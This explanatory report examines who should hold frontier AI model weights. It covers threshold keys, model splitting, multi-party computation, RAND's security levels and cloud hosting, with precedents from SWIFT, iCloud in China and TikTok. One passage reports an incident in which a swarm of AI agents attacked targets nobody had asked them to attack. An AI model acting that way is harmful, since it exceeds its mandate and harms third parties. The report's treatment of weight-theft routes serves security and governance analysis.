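A government can compel a key-management service in its own country. Supporters of shared custody would therefore divide a model's decryption key among several governments, so that no single state could decrypt the weights and a few states together could block decryption. This would also give countries without a frontier developer a say in how the model is used.

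### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, is an unusually concrete plan of this kind. He also posted it with footnotes as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He proposes that governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He bases the plan on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system.

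The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China would be more likely to join later as an ordinary member. The founders would hire one or more AI companies to build the models.

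| Provision | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The United States gets 52% of the votes, and most decisions need a simple majority | An American refusal to join, and slow decisions |
| Major decisions, such as releasing weights, need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders | The United States deciding the most important matters alone |
| Half the data centres are in the United States and the rest are in other founding states | An American refusal to join |
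| Leaders of every founding state have access to kill switches for the data centres | The United States taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI |
| Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, which open only if two thirds of the founders agree | The same takeover |
| Members train no frontier models for AI research outside the project | A race that leaves no time for safety work |
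| Outside countries that also refrain get a share of the equity and cheap access to some models | Theft, spying and rival projects |

MacAskill expects the United States to want the other founders' money, talent and chip supplies. The chip-supplying countries could also threaten to withhold equipment. He concedes such demands look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

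He supports the project only tentatively. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks it more likely than he did before that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. The note is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which comes from research that its authors do not currently plan to continue.

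### How a threshold key works

For the encryption, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing or something similar. The simplest arrangement would be to encrypt the weights with one short key and divide only that key among the holders. It would then be a threshold key, meaning that a set number of holders must combine their shares to use it.

To illustrate the method with a straight line, suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each person one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two people can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

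For six of nine founders, the dealer uses a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵ (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the key, *p* is a large prime number, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Founder number 1 receives *f*(1), founder number 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key. For every possible key, exactly one curve passes through any five points, so five founders can learn nothing about the key from their shares, however much computing power they have. If four founders refuse, only five shares remain and the weights stay locked.

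The dealer briefly knows the whole key. The founders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, with each contributing a random part, so nobody has the whole key until six of them combine their shares.

Suppose each founder is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least six are available is

Σ (from *k* = 6 to 9) C(9, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(9 − *k*) ≈ 99.2%

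where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* founders from nine. The same formula gives the risk of theft. If an attacker has a 20% chance of obtaining each share, again independently, the chance of obtaining at least six is about 0.3%. A single custodian with the same weaknesses would be available 90% of the time and lose the key 20% of the time, so on these assumptions dividing the key improves both reliability and security.

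### Five allies, one share short

The assumption of independence is doubtful for these nine countries. Five of them belong to the same intelligence alliance, and together they hold five of the six shares needed to open the weights. They exchange secrets and may use similar equipment to protect them, so an attacker who learned how to steal one share might be able to steal all five.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker who gets one of the five allies' shares always gets all five, and that the chance of this is 20%. The attacker then needs just one share from the other four founders and has a 59% chance of getting it. The overall chance of success is about 12%, nearly forty times the earlier figure. Shared custody also becomes less reliable if the five allies are always unavailable at the same time. The weights can then be opened only about 90% of the time, no better than with a single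 custodian.

The real figures probably lie between these extremes. The choice of founders is still useful, because the four chip-supplying countries have exactly enough shares to block the five allies. If the founders split along that line, neither group could open the weights without someone from the other.

### Votes that do not match the keys

With 52% of the votes, the United States can block any major decision. But decryption depends on how many founders agree, not on their share of the votes, so any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights over American objections. Those six could then run the model in the half of the data centres that would be outside the United States. The encryption, which MacAskill designed to guard against American defection, therefore leaves the United States exposed to defection by its partners.

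A nested key would remove the mismatch. The founders could make two keys, give one to the United States, and divide the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could recover it. Opening the weights would require both keys, so the United States could not do it alone. But an American refusal would lock everyone else out, which is what a country worried about being cut off fears most.

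The draft treaty attached to the note also omits the second condition for a major decision, the consent of two thirds of the founders. It requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and the draft leaves unclear whether the countries' votes would then be recalculated. If companies bought the whole 23% that the plan offers to non-founders, and the countries' votes were recalculated as shares of the remaining 77%, the United States would have 67.5% of the votes. It could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Requiring the founders' consent would prevent this, so the treaty should include that condition.

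### Once the weights are open

A threshold key protects the weights only until they are decrypted, and the project would need its best model running, and therefore decrypted, every day. Once six founders have combined their shares, a government that takes over a data centre where the model is running can use it without anyone's permission. Attested hardware could limit the key to approved software, but the host state would still control the building that houses the hardware.

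This is a serious weakness in the plan, because the takeover MacAskill fears would come after the project had created AGI, when the weights would probably already be readable in American data centres. The company that trained the model might also have a readable copy, unless it had used locking chips.

The kill switches could make the threshold effective again. If another founder cut the power in time, the chips would lose the readable weights from memory, and restarting the model would require six shares. This would fail if someone had already saved a copy or disabled the switch. MacAskill also thinks the United States might reject kill switches. He suggests instead that each founder own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy that fraction. The United States would find this easier to accept because the American chips would keep running, but the arrangement would also be a weaker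 check on the United States.

Threshold keys work better for weights that can stay locked for long periods, such as an emergency backup or a new model that the founders have not yet agreed to deploy.

### Dividing the model itself

To keep a veto while the model is running, the founders would have to divide the computation as well as the key. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance and lists three technical ways to do it: splitting the model, secure multi-party computation and trusted hardware.

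*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party different layers of a model. In the paper's example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. Alice processes the input and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer. Neither can run or train the whole model without the other, and the extra computation is minimal.

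Simply splitting the weights among nine founders would give each a veto. If each were available 90% of the time, all nine would be available only 39% of the time. Distance would also slow the model down. A chain of data centres through Europe, North America, East Asia and Australasia might cover 40,000 kilometres, and a signal in optical fibre would take about 0.2 seconds to travel that far. It would have to make the trip for each token (a word or part of a word), so the model could produce at most five tokens a second in any one conversation. The data centres could still handle many conversations at once.

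The founders could restore the six-of-nine rule by cutting the model into 126 pieces, one for each possible group of five founders, and giving a copy of each piece to each of the four founders outside that group. Any five founders would then lack exactly one piece, and any six would have them all. But if the pieces were equal in size, the five intelligence allies would together have more than 99% of the model, whereas five shares of a threshold key reveal nothing.

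Thieves who obtained only part of a model might be able to train a replacement for the missing piece. Martic and colleagues measured this risk by removing one layer from a trained model and dividing the cost of retraining it by the original cost of training. A ratio of 1 means that completing the model costs as much as training one from scratch. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more than its number of parameters. Residual networks, in which each block adds its result to what it received, were easier to complete than other networks. Language models usually have this structure too, so they may also be easier to complete, although the experiments covered only image recognition and game-playing. The researchers expected that much faster ways of retraining existed, so their measurements are upper limits on the protection that withholding a layer provides.

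*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that someone collects the pieces one at a time. The system it describes regularly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between pieces. One side multiplies its outgoing weights *V* by a random matrix *T*, and its neighbour multiplies its incoming weights *U* by the inverse, *T*⁻¹. Because *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*, the model's answers stay the same, but a piece stolen before a change doesn't fit one stolen after it. Doing this every 30 seconds added 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. In tests, repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60% as much training data as training one from scratch.

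Those are small drawbacks for substantial protection against a patient spy. But the tests used models with at most about a billion weights, and the design is meant for an attacker who controls only a small fraction of the machines. A government with half the project's data centres on its territory is a much more powerful attacker.

### Computing without seeing the weights

Secure multi-party computation gives stronger protection. The parties split every weight into random-looking shares, compute on them, and combine only the shares of the final answer. No party sees the readable weights, so a government that raided its own data centre would find only its own shares.

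Multi-party computation is too slow for a frontier model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, the first system to run a seven-billion-weight model this way took about five minutes per token with three parties. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-weight model would need about 12 hours per token. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines multi-party computation with calculation on encrypted numbers, was the fastest of the systems it was compared with, but it was still roughly 30,000 times slower than running the same small models normally on one chip. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which protected hardware added less than 7% overhead.

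There has been progress, however. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processed 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, a small language model from 2021, in about five seconds on two servers. The servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes of data and used up 66 gigabytes of single-use key material. The basic version protects the user's input but treats the weights as public, so hiding the weights as well would probably require more resources.

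These systems also rely on participants behaving in ways that rival governments might not. Ma and colleagues assume that their two servers follow the rules and do not collude. Many of the more efficient protocols for larger groups require an honest majority. With nine founders, they could withstand collusion by four, but the intelligence alliance has five members. Protocols that tolerate more colluders exist but are less efficient.

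### One layer at a monitored site

A cheaper compromise is to split the model in two. Each country could run most of it, but one central, monitored data centre would keep a layer that every calculation needs. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as a way for an international body to make sure it knows about all use of a model. The monitors could repeat a sample of the calculations to check that the inputs matched those the operator had declared.

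Governments that share custody could also screen requests automatically. In a related proposal, Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that reports only whether a request is permitted, so countries need not reveal their questions to each other. A multinational committee could examine the requests the classifier rejects. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the classifier could cost less than 10% as much as running the model.

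A central site would make approval revocable at any time, because it could stop cooperating. This protection depends on keeping the missing layer secret, and a country that recorded the layer's inputs and outputs could use them to train a substitute. *SLIP* (2024) describes a defence in which the trusted machine adds random numbers to the data it sends out and removes their effect from the reply, so that the untrusted machine cannot learn the secret part from the traffic. The proof assumes that the untrusted machine follows the protocol and that the part it holds is not valuable by itself.

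If the central site were in the United States, the other countries would still depend on American permission. Putting it in a neutral country would reduce that dependence, but that country's government could then stop the model everywhere, as could an accident at the site. Backup sites in other countries would help with both problems, but would also give thieves more places to steal the missing layer from.

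### Copies for licensed allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a different kind of alliance, in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would jointly pay for large training runs at heavily guarded sites in America. The US government would make the main decisions, because Belfield thinks it would be unlikely to accept being outvoted. Allies could object or withdraw but would have no formal vote.

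In one version of the plan, the project sends the finished model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which can adapt the model and sell access to it. In the other, the weights stay in one place and users everywhere connect to a central service.

The first version would protect allies from being cut off better than Intelsat for AGI would. If the United States withdrew, a licensed agency in the Netherlands with its own chips could keep running its copy, but a Dutch share of a threshold key would be useless without five others. Under the first version, however, the Dutch would have less say over how the next model was built and might never receive it.

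Each extra copy also adds a risk of theft, because an attacker needs to succeed against only one licensee. If ten licensees each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%. Licensees would therefore have to meet strict security standards, and an international agency would monitor them for copying and for training that gave the model dangerous abilities.

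Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, supervised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He also cites an older precedent, President Eisenhower's proposal to the United Nations for an international "nuclear bank" that would have custody of fissile material. Governments would have contributed uranium from their stocks, and the new agency would have stored and protected it for peaceful use. Belfield dates the proposal to September 1954, but Eisenhower made it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953.

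The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments created in 1957, became mainly an inspector. Countries kept their own nuclear material and let the agency check it. The IAEA did not open a reserve of low-enriched uranium until 2019, in Kazakhstan, from which a country can buy fuel if its normal supply fails. This history suggests that states accept inspection more readily than they give up custody, and that they agree more easily to an international stockpile as insurance than as a means of control.

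Uranium is also easier to supervise than weights. Inspectors can measure how much a power station receives, uses and has left, so diverted fuel shows up as missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. And power station fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, while a licensed agency would receive a finished model with all its abilities.

Belfield ranks the allied project below a purely national one for security, and below both national and private projects for feasibility. He favours it for other reasons, such as its legitimacy and a lower risk that one government misuses the technology.

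### Who gives orders to the key holders

Even if cryptography makes six shares necessary, the six people holding them may not decide independently. Each founding country's share would belong to an official whom its government appoints and can replace. A country could instead give its share to a court or parliament, or divide it among several institutions, but all of them would still be subject to the same national law.

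China's new identity system for AI agents shows the limit of dividing control within one country. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system splits the information that links an agent to its owner. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify the owner alone. But the researchers, some of whom work for state bodies that run parts of the system, acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can combine the two halves. They add that a threshold key has the same limit if all its holders are in one jurisdiction. In their view, the division still makes abuse more visible, because compelling both agencies leaves a record in two places.

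Custody by nine sovereign states is better than custody by two agencies of one state, because no single court has authority over six of the nine. But the governments can still put pressure on each other. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and Belfield doubts that they could easily replace that protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it. If its four intelligence allies had already agreed, the United States would need to persuade only one more government, and it could choose the one that depended on it most.

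## The case for leaving weights with their developers

Any custody arrangement gives another party access to the weights, or at least to the key that unlocks them, and that party can lose what it holds. Opponents of custody would therefore leave the weights with the company that trained them, require it to guard them much better, and let outsiders inspect its security.

They also argue that a custodian adds security risks beyond the extra copy of the weights, because an attacker can start with its employees, networks or suppliers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives examples of attacks through suppliers in its report on securing model weights. Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system, a kind of system a custodian would also need. Others used a supplier to break into Okta, which manages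 logins for other companies, and from there gained access to 366 companies.

A custodian may also be worse at security than the developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that if the US government took over AGI development, a careless or insecure project might harm national security more than leaving things as they are. The warning is about a project that builds models, but it would also apply to a public custodian with a readable copy of the weights.

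### How weights differ from stored data

The weights of a model in service are harder to protect than the mailboxes and documents that Microsoft's German trustee guarded. Such files can stay encrypted for years, and each belongs to one customer. Someone who breaks into a mail server gets only the mail on that server. A model in service has to run on many machines at once, and because all the copies are identical, a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. A developer that served a trillion-weight model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, with one copy on each eight-chip server, would have 12,500 running copies. Protected hardware can hide them from the data centre's staff, but not reliably from someone who can open the machines.

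Another difference is that developers replace model weights often. If a developer released a new model every four months and its custodian took six weeks to receive, test and install each one, the custodian's copy would be out of date about a third of the time. A faster handover would leave less time for the checks that justify having a custodian.

An old model gives little protection to a ministry that fears being cut off, especially if its rivals have the new one, but it may be enough for a thief. If last year's model can help someone write malware or design a pathogen, it can still do so after a better one is released. The custodian would have to delete old versions or keep guarding them long after it had any use for them.

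Another argument for leaving weights with their developers is expertise. A custodian can run a finished model if the developer supplies the software, as cloud companies already do, but improving the model takes knowledge of training methods, model design and past failures. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this know-how is generally scattered through code, documents, messages and people's heads rather than held in a single file, as weights can be, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. The paper lists 44 ways of obtaining it.

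A custodian would need much of this knowledge to update the model, so the developer would have to share its hardest-to-guard secrets along with the weights. Otherwise, the custodian would have to wait for the developer to supply each new version, much as Europe's licensed clouds wait for updates from Google and Microsoft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for the security of weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. The scale has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

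| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, logs of who has access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, tests by outside experts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and the developer's own staff | A few central copies, restricted ways of using them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
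| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

A layer counts as independent if the experts expect it to hold even after all the others have failed.

RAND's limits on copying become strict at SL3. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places, and most researchers use them only through software that the security team has checked. Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. No third-party service should have access to the weights.

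Giving a custodian's staff access to the weights would make theft easier, and one of RAND's suggestions makes it possible to estimate by how much. Under that suggestion, researchers could run any code they liked on a machine that held the weights, but each could take out only one gigabyte a month, and there would be perhaps 50 accounts. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could manage with four bits per weight, so a trillion-weight model comes to 500 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take out that much, and all 50 together would need ten months. If the custodian's staff received another 50 accounts on the same terms, all 100 users together would need five months. A conspiracy of 100 employees is far-fetched, but an attacker who took over the account system could use all the accounts without the employees' help.

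Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The RAND report supports having few holders, but it covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, not what a developer might do with its own model. Its advice also does not rule out having a vault company hold an encrypted backup without the key, and RAND accepts that a developer may store weights with a cloud company on a network reserved for sensitive data.

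### Security in 2026

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, as saying that there was still no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody could extract its weights. The same article says researchers had recovered entire chunks of an OpenAI model just by querying it. Changing who holds the weights would not stop such leaks, because they happen through normal use.

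Developers have made some progress. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which is close to what RAND had proposed. In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND writes that the measures at its lower levels match good practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but those levels offer little protection against states.

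A more telling sign came in November 2026, when Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

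Anthropic accepted a delay in a close race for the sake of security, which is a reason to trust developers. But the delay also suggests that one of the leading AI companies did not yet consider its defences good enough for the model it was about to train. A custodian due to receive that model would have had to meet the same standard by the same date.

RAND's ratings describe what was feasible in 2024, and attackers have since gained new tools. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. If agents make such attacks easier, criminals may manage ones that RAND's experts thought only states could carry out. A system that met SL3 in 2024 might then no longer meet it.

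### Amazon Bedrock

Some developers already let other companies hold their weights. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models only to Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat. Three years later, Amazon's documentation also covers proprietary OpenAI models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers them through Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many developers.

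A company that uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock sends its questions to AWS's machines. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS has a dedicated deployment account for each developer, which the developer cannot access. AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. Poolside, a developer whose models run on Bedrock, says AWS's deployment account stores its models in encrypted form. If a customer tunes a model on its own data, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, so there can be many copies of a popular model.

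| Party | Can it read the weights? | Can it stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It has its own original but cannot enter the account that holds AWS's copy | Only through AWS |
| AWS | Probably, if its internal controls allow it, because it runs the machines that decrypt them | Yes, for every customer |
| Customer | No, it receives only the model's answers | Only for its own staff, by declining to enable the model |

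AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access", with exceptions for detecting abuse of certain models. But this policy protects customers' questions and answers, not the developer's weights. To protect its weights, a developer relies on its contract with AWS and on AWS's internal controls. The US government could also order AWS to stop the service, as it could order the developer to do.

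Developers still have a good deal of power over AWS. In June 2026, AWS required customers who wanted to use certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to let it share their data with the developer. Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and developers (InfoQ, 2026). Securosis also asked whether customers could trust Anthropic to resist pressure from the US Defense Department to hand over their data.

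AWS now calls that setting "legacy". According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require AWS's own staff to review customers' content as a condition of access, and AWS does not pass the content on. This is better for customers who distrust the developer, but the developer still sets conditions for its custodian.

Even Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, changed its terms to offer a model its customers wanted. A small public custodian that needed the next version of a model would have less bargaining power, unless the law required the developer to supply it. Hosting a model on Bedrock also doesn't limit what the developer does with the original weights.

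### Oversight in place

Many people who would leave weights with their developers still want someone to oversee those developers. Outsiders can study a model closely without holding its weights. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes which parts of a model someone can access from what they may do with them, such as sampling answers, inspecting the model's workings or fine-tuning it. RAND's restricted interfaces would allow some of this without giving anyone the weights. For example, a tester could train the model to stop refusing requests and find out what it would then help with.

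In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law along these lines. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Embedded evaluators address a weakness of published safety reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can read internal documents and question engineers depends much less on that choice. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. Each evaluator is another insider who might leak something,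 but one who works through restricted interfaces adds less risk than a custodian with a copy of the weights.

Anthropic has also chosen to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. These objections are strong against voluntary promises but weaker against a law that a regulator enforces.

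In the United States, such a law is still a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the AI policy publication Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

The EU already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do all this without holding any weights. But restricting sales in Europe would not stop a developer from using the model in its own offices in California.

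### The custodians' reply

Supporters of custody answer that an inspector can report a breach but cannot prevent an owner from using weights it holds. Suppose the law requires a company to wait 60 days before using a new model to design the next one, and on the third day an evaluator discovers that the company has already started. Even if she reports it that evening, the regulator has to check her account and issue an order, which the company may challenge in court. The company can keep using the model throughout, because it has the weights, the chips and the staff. If a custodian had held the only key and the company had no readable copy, the work could not have begun.

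That is an advantage, but it would be hard to obtain here. The waiting period forbids one use of the model but allows others, such as safety tests. Once the custodian unlocked the model for testing, it would need its own inspectors to make sure the company did not also use it for the forbidden research.

The damage done while a regulator deliberates also depends on the breach. If the breach is research, which takes time, an order that arrives after two weeks could still prevent most of the harm. If the company publishes the weights or sells a copy, the harm may be permanent within hours. A regulator whose only power is to block releases would be too late to prevent theft or internal misuse, which, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, can happen before any release.

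Penalties can deter a company from breaking the rules, because it has revenue, buildings and executives within the regulator's reach. They deter it less if it expects the model to give it a decisive lead, since a fine of 3% of turnover might then seem worth paying. They are weaker still if the company's home government wants it to break the rules. If a developer misused its model on the US government's orders, an American inspector who discovered this would have to report it to that same government.

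## Can a custodian refuse a determined government?

Supporters and opponents of custody disagree about what happens when a government insists. No public case has tested this with frontier weights, but governments have put comparable pressure on companies that held payment messages, private photographs, a recommendation algorithm and a prosecutor's mailbox.

### SWIFT's American copy

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks send each other about payments. In the early 2000s it stored a copy of each message for 124 days at each of two data centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so that payments could continue if one site failed. As a result, even the record of a German company's payment to an Italian supplier was held in the United States.

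After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted to use SWIFT's messages to trace terrorists' money. The CIA had reportedly gained covert access to the network in the late 1990s and now wanted to expand it. The Treasury preferred a method with a legal basis, won the argument, and sent subpoenas to SWIFT's American data centre. SWIFT complied after negotiating some limits on the Treasury's access. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

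A Belgian report that autumn found SWIFT caught between American and European law. It also concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law, according to *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* (2006), an article by the digital rights group EDRi. In its own account of the findings, SWIFT adds that Belgium's privacy commission held it responsible because the commission had no jurisdiction over the American authorities. The commission thought SWIFT should have told European authorities about the subpoenas in time for them to negotiate a common arrangement with the United States.

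Europe eventually got such an arrangement, but only after SWIFT had moved the data. Around the end of 2009, SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland and stopped sending copies of messages between European customers to the United States. American officials chose to negotiate, though they might have argued that SWIFT's American office could still retrieve the messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. Europol, the EU's police agency, now checks each American request before SWIFT has to answer it.

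The move therefore gave European institutions a say over American access but did not end it, and it took almost nine years. It also did not help SWIFT resist a different kind of demand. In November 2018, SWIFT cut off several Iranian banks after the United States had reimposed sanctions, which the EU opposed, and warned that SWIFT itself could become a target.

A developer's backup of its weights in another country would be exposed in the same way. If a custodian blocks the legal route, an intelligence agency may also go back to covert access of the kind the CIA had earlier.

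### iCloud's keys in China

In 2014 Apple started storing Chinese users' data on servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned company. Fortune (2014) quoted Apple's assurance that the data was encrypted and that China Telecom could not read it. A source told Reuters that the keys would stay outside China. Many supporters of encryption would recommend this initial arrangement, but even then it was unclear whether Apple could refuse an official demand.

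China could change the law, so it did not need to break iCloud's encryption. According to Amnesty International, legislation that took effect in 2017 allowed only Chinese companies to operate cloud services in China. On 28 February 2018 Apple handed the operation of iCloud in China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company set up and funded by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also moved the encryption keys for Chinese accounts into the country. In a statement quoted in The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*, Apple said it had argued against applying the law to iCloud but was "ultimately unsuccessful". Apple could have closed the service in China, but it reasoned that this would leave its customers with less privacy.

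MacRumors (2018) reported that the local operator moved the data to China Telecom's cloud storage business that July. China Telecom had also stored the files in 2014, but this time the keys were in China too.

Apple maintained that it alone controlled the keys and that China had no back door, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Privacy concerns raised as Apple moves iCloud keys to China*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that the Chinese government could seize the server that held them (Apple World Today's *Apple to begin hosting Chinese users iCloud accounts*). Both could be right, because Apple may well have controlled the keys from day to day but would keep that control only as long as the host state respected it. Chinese authorities could also now demand an account's contents through Chinese legal procedures, whereas they had previously needed help from American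 courts.

The iCloud vault that guards users' stored passwords may have been better protected. According to *Apple in China* (2018), a post on Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, the vault wipes a user's keys after too many wrong PIN guesses, and even Apple cannot open it. Green reasoned that if Chinese users still had this feature, either some of their data was out of the Chinese government's reach or Apple had weakened the vault.

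Governments can also object to such vaults. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British customers its strongest iCloud encryption, after Britain reportedly ordered it to provide access. The method also works better for passwords, which can stay locked until their owner needs them, than for models in constant use.

### TikTok and Oracle

In TikTok's case, the United States was the host state and China the home state. American officials feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, would give Beijing access to American users' data or let it influence what they saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a ring-fenced scheme with the American cloud company Oracle as a partner. According to Fortune (2026), TikTok would store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and even let American officials examine its code.

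This was more than most European customers have got from an American cloud company, but Congress still thought it inadequate. In 2024 it passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The president then postponed enforcement for a year while negotiations continued. The joint venture formed in January 2026 leaves ByteDance with just under 20%. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each have 15%.

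In the end, ByteDance's ownership had to change. European critics of American clouds had argued that a company remains subject to its home country's laws wherever it operates, and Congress in effect applied the same argument to a Chinese company.

Of the assets in these cases, TikTok's recommendation algorithm most resembles frontier weights, because it is also a trained model. According to the announcement published by Silver Lake, the joint venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, test it, update it and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. Oracle will also help to review the source code continually. An American-controlled company thus gained the power to store, run and update its own version of a model built by a Chinese company.

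China could have stopped ByteDance from transferring TikTok's recommendation algorithm to the US joint venture, because it has required an export licence for such algorithms since 2020. ByteDance reportedly licensed the algorithm to the joint venture and kept the original. A government that wants custody of a foreign developer's weights may face the same obstacle, since it can exclude the developer from its market but cannot force the developer's home state to let the weights leave.

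The joint venture reduced Beijing's legal reach and increased Washington's. That is probably an improvement for Americans who worry about Chinese intelligence, but it does not help those who worry about American intelligence, because Oracle is an American company and a government contractor.

### The prosecutor's mailbox

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Khan also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain, his home country.

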